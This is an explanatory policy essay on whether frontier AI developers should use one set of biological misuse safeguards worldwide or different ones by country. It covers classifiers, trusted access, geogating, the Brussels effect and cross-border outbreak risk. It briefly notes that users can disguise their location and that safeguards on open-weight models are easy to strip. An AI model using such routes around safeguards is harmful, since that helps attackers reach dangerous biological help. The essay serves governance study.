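# One worldwide set of biological safeguards or different ones by country: the choice facing frontier AI developers

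## What biological safeguards consist of and how they can vary by country

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They contain a good deal of biological knowledge, and their developers add protections to keep them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Developers train the models themselves to decline certain requests. Outside the model, they filter questions and answers, check accounts, and give freer access to scientists they have vetted. A user's safeguard configuration is the full set of protections that applies to that user, with all its settings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published, all of which include commitments to safeguards on deployed models.

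A developer with users in many countries also has to decide whether they all get the same configuration. On 1 September 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but the service passed requests about life-science research to one of the company's less capable Opus models. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for vetted users, who at its release all belonged to a set of US organisations. Suppose a virologist in Lyon and another in Texas had both asked for help that day in planning an experiment with a live virus. By default, both would have received the Opus model's answer. The Texan could have received Mythos 5.1's answer if her institution was in the set, but the virologist in Lyon could not, although Anthropic said it was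 working with the US government to admit international partners.

Whether the two should get the same answer depends partly on how much information a safeguard can get from the request itself, which in biology is often very little.

### Dual use

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that reads only the text of a request can detect these steps but can only infer their purpose.

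Asking users about their purpose has limited value, because a person with bad intentions can lie and an honest person may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers to make biological weapons while most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The company concluded that in highly technical areas a filter alone cannot allow beneficial uses and also prevent harmful ones.

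Some biological questions, however, are clearly safe or clearly dangerous to answer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, describes a test of 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote and sorted into three sets. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, because the information could contribute to a catastrophe. It should always answer another 144, which are harmless even when they touch on risky topics. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, and SecureBio recommends refusing them for the general public and answering them for verified researchers.

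The request from Lyon and Texas most likely belongs with those 149. The case for considering a user's country is strongest for these prompts, because the right answer depends on who is asking. SecureBio's scheme gives users in every country the same answer to the catastrophic prompts and the harmless ones. Developers disagree widely about where to draw these lines. *BioTIER* (2026) found that refusal rates across 52 models varied by more than 90 percentage points on prompts the models should refuse to the public. The answer a scientist gets therefore already depends heavily on which model they use, even without safeguards that vary by country.

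### Uplift

Developers decide how strong the safeguards must be by estimating uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it. Uplift can be thought of as the chance that someone completes a dangerous task with the model minus the chance that the same person completes it with other resources. The second probability needs a baseline, and developers have picked different ones. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading developers, and its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. A fixed year has an advantage, because if the baseline moves forward as public tools improve, the measured uplift of each new model can stay flat while its absolute capability climbs.

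The Forum's members agreed in substance on one threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Several members also had a threshold for help to trained experts. The word "significantly" leaves room for judgement. The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials.

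None of the thresholds on the Forum's list refers to a country. Capability is a property of the model, so a model that crosses a threshold has crossed it for users in every country. The people likely to ask for help, and the other obstacles they face, can differ from place to place.

### One request through the layers

Developers stack several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. If two filters each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss one in a hundred. Real filters probably do worse, since filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar requests. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats layering as the general approach among developers. The most common layers it lists are trained refusals and automatic monitoring of inputs and outputs.

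The service first checks the account and location behind the request from Lyon. It compares the user's internet address with a list of countries and blocks or admits the connection. This layer is designed to vary by country and needs no retraining to do so. Every other country-specific setting relies on it, so a mistake here affects them too. Some users disguise their location, and how often that works has to be judged from the evidence on evasion.

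A developer can apply rules based on location with the equipment it already has, but a user's location does not establish their nationality, so rules based on nationality require it to know who its users are. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the restriction. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes what identity checks might involve, including scans of identity documents and faces.

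The input classifier comes next. It is a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores how dangerous the request is. The developer chooses the score at which the classifier flags a request. Suppose the virologists' request scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The service would block it at a threshold of 0.3 but let it through at 0.6. A developer could set different thresholds for France and the United States without changing the classifier or the model. The developer also sets what happens to flagged requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to reroute them to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, instead of simply refusing them.

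Changing what a classifier counts as dangerous takes more work. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to answer ordinary medical and educational questions that its first, very broad classifier had blocked. The company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's written rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, and retraining and testing the classifier. Biology-related rerouting fell by about 85 per cent in its tests, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Retraining a classifier is a much smaller job than retraining a frontier model. Countries that define danger differently may still need separate classifiers, whereas one classifier with two thresholds can serve two countries that differ only in how strict they want to be.

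If the request passes, it reaches the model, which may still refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of good refusals and by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. This training adjusts the weights, the numbers the model uses to produce every answer. Users in Lyon and Texas share the same weights, so this layer cannot differ between them unless the developer trains and hosts a second version of the model. The same is true of deeper measures, such as filtering dangerous texts out of the training data. A developer can add standing instructions to conversations from one country, or route them to a different model, without changing the weights.

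An output classifier then checks the answer and can block it. This catches dangerous replies to innocent-looking questions. Its thresholds can vary by country, just as those for input filters can. Each filter adds some delay.

The last layer works after the conversation has ended. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it ran more powerful classifiers offline to find attempts to evade the real-time ones. Reviewers can also look at an account's behaviour over weeks, which may expose someone gathering dangerous knowledge in small, harmless-looking pieces. They can ban the account and pass what they learn to the teams that train the classifiers. A developer could review accounts from some countries more closely, again without retraining, provided that it keeps records. Some business customers pay for services that store nothing, but Anthropic now considers at least basic data retention necessary for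 safe access to advanced biology.

### Weights and serving system

Of these layers, only the trained refusal is in the model's weights. The others are in the serving system, the software that a developer runs between the user and the model and can change quickly. SecureBio found that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dangerous and dual-use prompts rose by almost 30 per cent over about three months, which it attributes to new refusals in the interface through which other software reaches the model. The model's answers to harmless prompts did not get worse. Safeguards in the serving system can also be easy to turn off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one internal flag had disabled both the blocking and the logging for some of Anthropic's traffic.

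Even if a developer turns off every classifier for a vetted scientist, the model keeps the refusals trained into its weights, and those are the same for all users. A developer that expects to run several configurations therefore has a reason to train in only the refusals it would want for everyone and leave contested cases to classifiers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, share one set of weights but offer a virologist quite different services.

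### Three kinds of variation by country

"Different safeguards in different countries" can describe three separate arrangements, and evidence about one of them seldom carries over to the others.

A developer can withhold its service from an entire country. Anthropic does this through its Supported Regions Policy, which sets out where people may use Claude. The Frontier Model Forum lists this practice, which it calls "geogating", as a biological safeguard, reasoning that it keeps powerful models from actors in states that may be pursuing biological weapons. However, geogating blocks schoolteachers as well as weapons scientists, and the Forum concedes that sanctions lists often match the actual threats poorly.

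The developer can also serve both countries with different settings. The virologist in Lyon would have an account and get answers, but the classifier would intervene at a lower score than in Texas or reroute more topics. Ordinary users of the same model would then get different configurations depending on their country, and the stricter one would affect everyone there, including students who would never apply for special access. The engineering exists, as Fable and Mythos demonstrate, although the configuration their users get depends on vetting rather than country.

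The remaining arrangement gives ordinary users everywhere the same configuration but makes eligibility for trusted access depend on country. Mythos 5.1 had this arrangement at its release. A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* had confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to Opus-class models for the time being, while the company set up an access programme with the US government. The two virologists therefore had the same default, but only one had a chance of getting trusted access. Far fewer people notice this kind of difference, but their research depends on whether they get access.

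These arrangements are easy to confuse. A company can truthfully say that its classifiers are identical worldwide even if a user in Texas can get an answer that a user in Lyon cannot. A company that blocks users in twenty countries may still have only one configuration to test and maintain.

### Openly released weights

All three arrangements assume that users reach the model through the developer. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can no longer block connections, adjust thresholds or reject applications. A company that hosts an open model can add its own classifiers and regional blocks, but a user who dislikes them can run the model elsewhere.

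Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards built into the weights, and these are weak. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, said in October 2026 that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She called removing the safeguards "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". Many open models refuse little even with their safeguards intact. In SecureBio's test, the best open model refused fewer than half of the prompts it should have refused from members of the public.

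This narrows the choice to models that developers keep on servers they or their partners control, and it limits what any configuration of those models can achieve. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months, and argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if a capable and permissive open model is free to download. Guerra is more reserved about what follows from that. She describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process that also requires materials, laboratory work and a means of release, and she wants obstacles throughout that process.

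## The case for one configuration worldwide

A developer that hosts its own model can use one safeguard configuration in every country or different ones in different countries. Two independent arguments favour a single configuration. The commercial argument is that a company obliged to build a strict version for one large market will often find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere. The risk argument is that outbreaks cross borders, so weak safeguards in one country endanger people in all the others. The risk would be the same even if a second configuration cost nothing, and a developer with no interest in outbreaks might still use one configuration to save money.

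### The Brussels effect and the California effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained how European Union rules come to shape products sold far outside Europe. A Columbia Law School news article on her work, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, contrasts this market-driven influence with treaties, which governments agree to, and sanctions, which coerce them. A company changes its product to keep its European customers, then sells the changed product elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two. Lawyers call this the de facto Brussels effect, to distinguish it from the de jure kind, in which other governments copy the European law.

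*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists Bradford's five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies want to stay in it. The regulator must be able to design and impose rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too. The target must be inelastic, meaning that demand does not shrink much or move elsewhere when the rule is introduced. The product must be hard to split into a European version and a version for other markets. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit that the conditions are cumulative, so failing any one of them weakens the prediction.

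The political scientist David Vogel had earlier described a similar pull within the United States and named it the California effect. His best-known example is cars. Designing a car is expensive but building another is comparatively cheap, so a manufacturer that has to meet California's standards has a reason to sell the same car in other states. The effect matters here because California also regulates frontier AI. METR lists both the state's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as guidance relevant to developers' safety policies.

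### When one version is cheaper than two

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung turned Bradford's conditions into a comparison of profits. According to Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a company that has decided to stay in the EU will offer its EU-compliant product elsewhere when

R(strict) − V(strict) > R(other) − V(other) − F − D

Every term refers to business outside the EU. R is revenue and V is the running cost of compliance, with the strict version on the left and a separate version on the right. F is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The cost of developing the strict version is left out because the company has already paid it.

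Suppose a developer would lose $10 million a year by applying its European biological safeguards outside Europe, because some laboratories would switch to a competitor. If running costs are equal, the developer will add a second configuration if it costs $6 million a year to build, test and maintain, but not if it costs $15 million. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a developer uses one configuration worldwide depends on the cost of a second one as well as the strictness of the law.

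### The five conditions applied to biological safeguards

The EU meets the condition on market size. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that it accounts for between 5 and 20 per cent of worldwide AI spending. Most customers never ask a question that a biology classifier would flag, so a developer is unlikely to give up that much business over biological safeguards alone.

Regulatory capacity is less certain. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra staff to enforce it, which critics thought was far too few. Almada notes that the EU has since hired legal and technical experts for its AI Office. But judging a biological safeguard requires people who understand both pathogens and classifiers.

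The Act's strictness is doubtful for a different reason. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes the Act as very procedural and open-ended. When a rule tells developers to assess and reduce a risk, instead of setting a fixed limit like those for lead in paint, two diligent companies can end up with different classifiers and thresholds. A procedural law is therefore more likely to spread a way of working than a particular configuration.

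Most people will not move abroad to escape AI rules. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect consumers to leave Europe for this reason, although they thought some might use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to reach services abroad. Specialists are more likely to switch models. A biologist whose questions are repeatedly blocked can turn to an open-weight model, and outside Europe she may also find closed models with looser settings. A developer that applies the strictest safeguards everywhere therefore risks losing the customers who use its models' biological abilities most.

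Biological safeguards are furthest from meeting the condition that the product cannot be divided. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish early from late "forking", the point in production where one product becomes two. A developer has to fork early and pay for much of the work twice if a law requires different training data, but can fork late and cheaply if the law requires only a change near the user. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that requirements would be cheap to confine to the EU if a company could meet them by filtering a model or changing the interface through which customers reach it. Classifiers, thresholds and account rules all belong in this group, while trained refusals require an early fork.

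A company with two versions must also know which customers should get each one. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because regulators would probably accept a check of the user's IP address. That is plausible for rules based on location, but in June 2026 Anthropic faced a rule based on nationality. It could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A rule about some users thus determined the service for all of them, much as Bradford's theory would predict when a company cannot divide its product.

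The commercial argument is therefore weak on engineering costs but stronger on testing. A developer can change a threshold in minutes, but it then has to test how many dangerous requests the new setting lets through and how many legitimate ones it blocks. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company with separate versions can reuse less of the documentation it prepared for European regulators. Each configuration adds a set of results to produce, explain and update as the model changes.

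A single standard also helps protect a company's reputation. Customers may criticise a company that applies lower standards outside Europe, as campaigners criticised Nestlé over products it sold in some developing countries. Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI companies were especially exposed to such criticism because the press watches them closely and their employees have a record of protest. A developer could expect the same criticism if it had weaker protections against biological weapons in poorer countries or gave scientists there a worse research tool, so reputation is a reason for uniform safeguards more than for strict ones.

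Courts could add to the pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that if a company finds a fault through its European risk procedures, an American court might conclude that the company had good reason to expect the same fault in the United States. They also speculate that some companies might separate their products so that European findings did not apply elsewhere. That would be difficult if the products shared one set of weights, because a dangerous ability found in one would also be present in the others.

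Some costs discourage companies from offering one strict version worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook used between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, a workforce that grows almost in proportion to the number of users. Paying people to review flagged biology conversations is a similar running cost. Companies that already sell different versions are also more likely to keep doing so, and Anthropic already runs Fable and Mythos on the same weights.

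### What became of the 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast before the release of ChatGPT, based on a draft of the AI Act that placed no specific duties on general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act, and they were most confident about products such as medical devices, which manufacturers tend to design once for the whole world. For general-purpose models, they expected an effect in some cases, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether compliance required early forking. They also thought the effect was more likely in a market with few sellers, because large companies could all adopt the same standard without putting any of them at a disadvantage. Google and Facebook had done this with an EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which they applied worldwide.

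Later writers have been more doubtful. Almada expected the Act to have less influence than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He thought companies might lobby against the Act or avoid its effects abroad by selling different versions of their products outside the EU, and that governments wanting digital sovereignty might choose their own approach. Crum thought it too early to measure the Act's influence but found the first signs discouraging, including pressure from the Trump administration against European digital rules. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that the effect has weakened because many countries now want models trained on their own languages and cultures, under their own rules.

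Most of this concerns whether other governments will copy the Act. A developer could apply European safeguards in Brazil even if Brazil passed no similar law, so a weak de jure effect does not rule out a de facto one. None of the three tested the forecast on biological safeguards. A developer's use of one configuration worldwide would not confirm the forecast either, since the developer might have chosen it without any law. The forecast remains unresolved, though its reasoning about late forking suggests a weak effect for classifiers.

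### Harm that crosses borders

The argument from risk is that weak biological safeguards in one country can endanger people in others. A contagious pathogen released in Canada can reach France however strict the French safeguards are. Privacy is different because the main victims of mishandled personal data are the people the data describe, so a French privacy rule can protect people in France almost fully even if Canada has no such rule.

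Suppose ten countries have equal numbers of potential attackers. With loose safeguards, the annual chance that someone in a given country uses a model's help to start an international outbreak is 1 in 1,000. Strict safeguards cut it to 1 in 5,000. These numbers are also invented.

| Countries with strict safeguards | Approximate yearly chance of an outbreak | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – |
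| One | 0.92% | 8% |
| All ten | 0.20% | 80% |

The one strict country bears the full burden of blocked research and gets a tenth of the available protection. The other nine share that protection without the burden. Each government therefore has a reason to prefer loose safeguards at home and strict ones abroad, and if they all act on it, everyone is worse off than under a common rule. If the rule had protected privacy instead, the strict country would have kept nearly all the benefit.

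The calculation understates the case for one worldwide configuration because it assumes that attackers in each country can get only the answers available there. Information travels more easily than a pathogen, and anyone who gets a dangerous answer in a country with loose safeguards can send it to someone in a country with strict ones. Strict safeguards therefore protect a country even less than the small reduction in the table suggests.

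This also makes worldwide adoption different from the spread of the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites offered users in the United States the right to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. That helped Americans but did little for Europeans. If a developer extends European biological safeguards to the United States, Europeans become safer too. The EU and the United States therefore each have a direct interest in the settings that the other's users get.

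A developer can apply the same safeguards to every user of its model, including those in countries with no relevant law, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. A treaty could in principle solve the problem, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that international committees working on guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology have struggled with inadequate funding, weak enforcement and the speed of AI development.

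The case for uniformity is weaker for toxins and for pathogens that do not spread between people, because they do most of their damage where someone releases them. It also supports a minimum level of protection but gives no reason to stop a country from asking for more. It applies only to refusals that reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Of the three sets of prompts in *BioTIER*, it bears most heavily on those a model should refuse to everyone, since blocking the harmless ones in one country does not make people in another safer.

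The same reasoning applies between developers. One company's strict worldwide configuration does little if a competitor offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a related case in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a powerful model so they could strengthen their defences before its wider release. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success, which depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

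### A common way to measure safeguards

Developers cannot agree on a minimum level unless they can compare their safeguards, and they currently have no agreed way to do so. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations for changing this.

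| Recommendation to developers | What outsiders could then compare |
|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks by category of biological risk, with the rate of false refusals | How much dangerous material each developer blocks, and how much legitimate work it blocks as well |
| 2. Report robustness in a standard form | How easily users can get past the safeguards, and how capable the model is when they do |
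| 3. Report on each major deployment configuration instead of once per model | Whether the same model has weaker protection on one platform or access tier than on another |
| 4. Specify how safeguards tighten as uplift grows within a capability tier | How much extra protection each developer adds for a given rise in danger |
| 5. Report how they reassess safeguards after new findings | How each developer responds to a newly discovered weakness |
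| 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable | Which researchers can get fuller help, and from whom |
| 7. Add oversight wherever they relax restrictions on the model | What each developer puts in place of the restrictions it removes |

GovAI's recommendations extend an earlier standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce that standard, *STREAM*, which starts with chemical and biological benchmarks. Reports that follow it show how much a model might help an attacker. Under GovAI's recommendations, developers would also report how well they prevent attackers from getting that help.

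GovAI would standardise the evidence that safeguards are adequate, rather than give all users the same configuration. It assumes in its third recommendation that a developer may run several configurations, and in its sixth it asks for a separate route for researchers. Standardising the evidence would still affect the choice between one configuration and many, because a developer with different settings for France and the United States might have to show that each was adequate. Using different settings would therefore take more work, but it would also be easier to defend, since outsiders could check whether the looser setting met the minimum.

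The GovAI report is weakest on safeguards outside the model, such as access controls and monitoring after release, where differences between countries are most likely to arise. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and do not cover the whole system. Its framework for safeguards outside the model is preliminary, as are the composite "safeguard levels" it outlines for judging a deployment against different kinds of attacker. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

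Some international work on shared methods has begun. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have set up a working group of experts from China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States on how to evaluate models' biological capabilities. It is easier to agree on how to measure what models can do than on what they should refuse.

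### Mistakes copied everywhere

A uniform rule spreads its faults as widely as its protection. Almada warns of "regulatory monocultures", in which many countries rely on the same concepts and all become vulnerable when technology or society changes. A single company can create the same problem with a worldwide configuration. If a classifier is too broad, as Fable 5's first biology classifier was, it affects students in every country. The company can correct the fault everywhere too, but until it does, there is no unaffected country whose experience might have revealed the problem sooner.

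The strictest rule is also not necessarily the best designed. The first draft of the AI Act required the data used for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Siegmann and Anderljung thought this nearly impossible to achieve, and the French presidency of the EU Council later proposed a softer version. A company that had adopted the draft as its world standard would have spent heavily on a requirement it probably could not meet. A badly written biological rule could do more harm by blocking vaccine research everywhere while allowing more dangerous requests.

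A developer may not always be able to comply everywhere by following the strictest country's rules, because countries can be strict about different things. Some biological safeguards depend on stored conversations, and one country might require more record-keeping for security while another restricted it for privacy. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed, for simplicity, that a product complying with EU law would comply with all other laws, but that may not hold for these safeguards.

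Using different settings across countries may increase the chance that at least one fails, even if the average classifier is no worse. An attacker looking for dangerous information needs just one source, so if ten countries have ten different classifiers, the attacker can look for the weakest. This makes the monoculture objection less persuasive when it relies on the idea that variety limits damage, as it can for a farmer who plants several kinds of wheat and loses only one of them to a disease.

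Variety is more useful than uniformity for learning which safeguards work. In its taxonomy of safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum makes no claim about the ideal combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. Crum prefers experimentalist governance, in which countries try different policies, watch one another's results and copy what works. A developer can get part of this benefit without dividing its users by country. It can test two classifiers on the same prompts before release, or try a new one on a random sample of accounts, provided both versions meet the minimum standard for catastrophic requests. Such trials can measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses and how many scientists it blocks, but even with those results, governments may reasonably disagree about how much blocked research is acceptable for a given reduction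 in risk.

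## The case for different safeguards in different countries

If governments can reasonably disagree about how much research to block for a given gain in safety, a developer has some reason to use different safeguards in different countries. Few people defend this view as a whole. Some scholars predict that companies will offer different versions of their AI products in different countries because doing so is cheap. Others think countries should set their own rules, and American security analysts want safeguards that preserve their country's technological lead. Another argument is that the same answer is more dangerous in some countries than in others, but it has to be pieced together from biosecurity research.

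### Software is easier to divide than cars

The Brussels effect depends on products being expensive to make in two versions. In 2022 Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, predicted in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the effect would be clear for AI built into machinery and medical devices, because making two versions requires two production processes and two sets of tests. He expected a weaker effect for many other AI systems, since code is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt.

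Engler thought much depended on how closely a system's users are connected. LinkedIn would struggle to follow different rules in Europe and elsewhere because its algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from one worldwide network of members. A firm that builds software to sort job applications already makes separate models for different openings, and perhaps for different regions, so it could apply the EU's rules only to the models its customers use there. It might still keep performance logs everywhere, because extending an existing logging system is cheap. Engler doubted that it would pay for human oversight where no law required it.

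A frontier model resembles both. All its users share one set of weights, much as LinkedIn's members share one network. But the answer a virologist gets in Texas does not depend on the answer another gets in Lyon, and the developer can treat each request differently. If Engler's reasoning carries over to biological safeguards, developers will tend to keep similar logs worldwide while varying classifier thresholds and the amount of human review. This is an extrapolation, because Engler wrote before ChatGPT and mainly about uses such as hiring and education.

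Markus Anderljung was more confident than Engler of a Brussels effect, but he agrees with him about the mechanism. When the two debated at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in November 2022, Anderljung repeated his point that late forking is cheap and wondered whether they agreed on everything except how to summarise their views (*Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*).

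The ease of varying safeguards by country matters mainly where laws differ, and few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and neither had finished. Peru had passed two laws modelled on the Act, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Norway was adopting the Act itself. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches. South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk but left out its heavy inspections before launch, and capped fines at about €21,000, whereas the EU's can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A developer that applies Europe's rules only in Europe therefore breaks no equivalent law in most of these countries.

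Bologa concedes that a few large companies might still find it cheaper to build a single version to the EU's specifications, in which case their suppliers would have to meet the requirements too. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, offers some evidence of wider influence. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. However, an American company that sells in Europe would have to mention the Act anyway, so the figure does not show which rules it follows at home. According to the same article, some US firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

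The divisibility argument is strong as a prediction about costs, but it gives developers no reason to want two configurations. A company that can cheaply give Brazil weaker biological safeguards than France still needs a justification for doing so.

### The same answer where defences differ

One possible justification is that countries differ in how well they can stop an attacker who already has dangerous information. The argument runs as follows:

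1. A dangerous answer is not a weapon. Whoever receives it must still obtain materials, do laboratory work and avoid the police.
2. Some countries are better than others at stopping people at these stages.
3. The same answer therefore adds more risk in a country with weak defences.
4. Blocking the answer holds up legitimate research in both kinds of country.
5. A setting that strikes the right balance in one country will therefore be too strict or too loose in another.

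The claim about later stages has wide support. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that some developers will probably release language models with no safeguards. It argues for securing the steps between a plan and an attack, especially the purchase of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer.

Countries differ widely in how they regulate the screening of synthetic DNA orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Many providers in low- and middle-income countries have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject. In the United States, by contrast, a White House policy of 5 November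 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify customers and sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

Laboratory rules also differ between countries. In a discussion published by the US National Academies, a speaker who had compared several countries' biotechnology documents found the American ones the most comprehensive, with much more on dual-use research. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity, and that enforceable penalties exist only under a programme covering certain agents and toxins. Guidance and self-governance cover much of the rest.

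The argument can be written as a formula. For a given country,

added yearly risk = n × u × s

Here n is the number of people who would attempt an attack in a year. The uplift, u, is how much the model's answer raises each person's chance of having a workable plan, and s is the chance that someone with a workable plan gets past the country's remaining defences. As an invented example, suppose two countries each have 10 would-be attackers a year, and the answer raises their chance of a workable plan by one percentage point. In the well-defended country, 1 in 1,000 people with a plan succeeds, and in the other, 1 in 50. The answer then adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 in the first country and 1 in 500 in the second. If the research the answer makes possible justified an added yearly risk of up to 1 in 1,000, a developer should give the answer in the first country and block it in the second.

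On this reasoning, the countries with the weakest defences, which are often the poorest, should have the strictest safeguards. The argument does not support matching safeguards to each country's AI law, which could have the opposite effect. The EU has both a demanding AI law and a policy of promoting DNA screening, so its users would get strict safeguards even though it is comparatively well defended, while users in a country with neither would get loose ones.

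The main weakness of the argument is that an attacker can get the model's answer in one country and act in another. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an article in The Scientist calling for mandatory screening, describes DNA as "remarkably indifferent to legislative geography". The article is about differences between American states, but buyers can also look for suppliers abroad. In the example above, if half the attackers in the well-defended country could use the other country's weaker defences, the added risk in the well-defended country would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 950, and the developer should no longer give the answer.

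Supporters of different settings would therefore need evidence that national defences stop people who are willing to look abroad. Researchers could start by counting providers with published screening policies, but some companies may screen without saying so and others may screen badly. Test orders, including orders from abroad, would be more informative. Researchers would also need to compare how often laboratory inspectors and police in each country detect suspicious work, and estimate how many people there would attempt an attack. Those people may be too few and too well hidden to count.

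The estimates would also go out of date. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the US standards institute, NIST, that current screening tools might miss new sequences designed with AI, which could reduce the advantage of countries that screen. Zakaria and colleagues instead want to narrow the gaps between countries by lowering the cost of screening and letting providers adopt it in steps, because imperfect defences work best when many countries use them consistently.

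### Rules from another country's legislature

If a developer applies European rules worldwide, a scientist in Brazil may lose access to an answer that her own country's legislature would have allowed. She cannot vote in European elections and has no representative to complain to. People can object that those who live under a rule had no part in making it, even if they don't think the rule itself is bad.

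Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* adds a third route by which EU rules reach other countries, besides the de facto and de jure effects. Some provisions of the Act apply directly to companies abroad, which the article calls "a de jure extension of EU sovereignty". The routes differ in how much say other countries have. A legislature that copies the Act, as in the article's example of Chile, can debate and amend the text first, whereas no Chilean institution approves a company's decision to extend a European safeguard to Chile.

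Crum's experimentalist governance gives the objection a theoretical basis, because it lets each country decide how to pursue shared goals such as safety and innovation. Policies may converge as evidence accumulates, but Crum thinks they may rightly stay different where countries' circumstances differ in lasting ways. Governments have not agreed even on general statements. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and every EU member state supported.

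Developers sometimes accept the need for local variation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. It encourages other governments to adapt the recommendations to their own "capacity and authority". The advice is for lawmakers, so it does not commit the company to different safeguards for different users.

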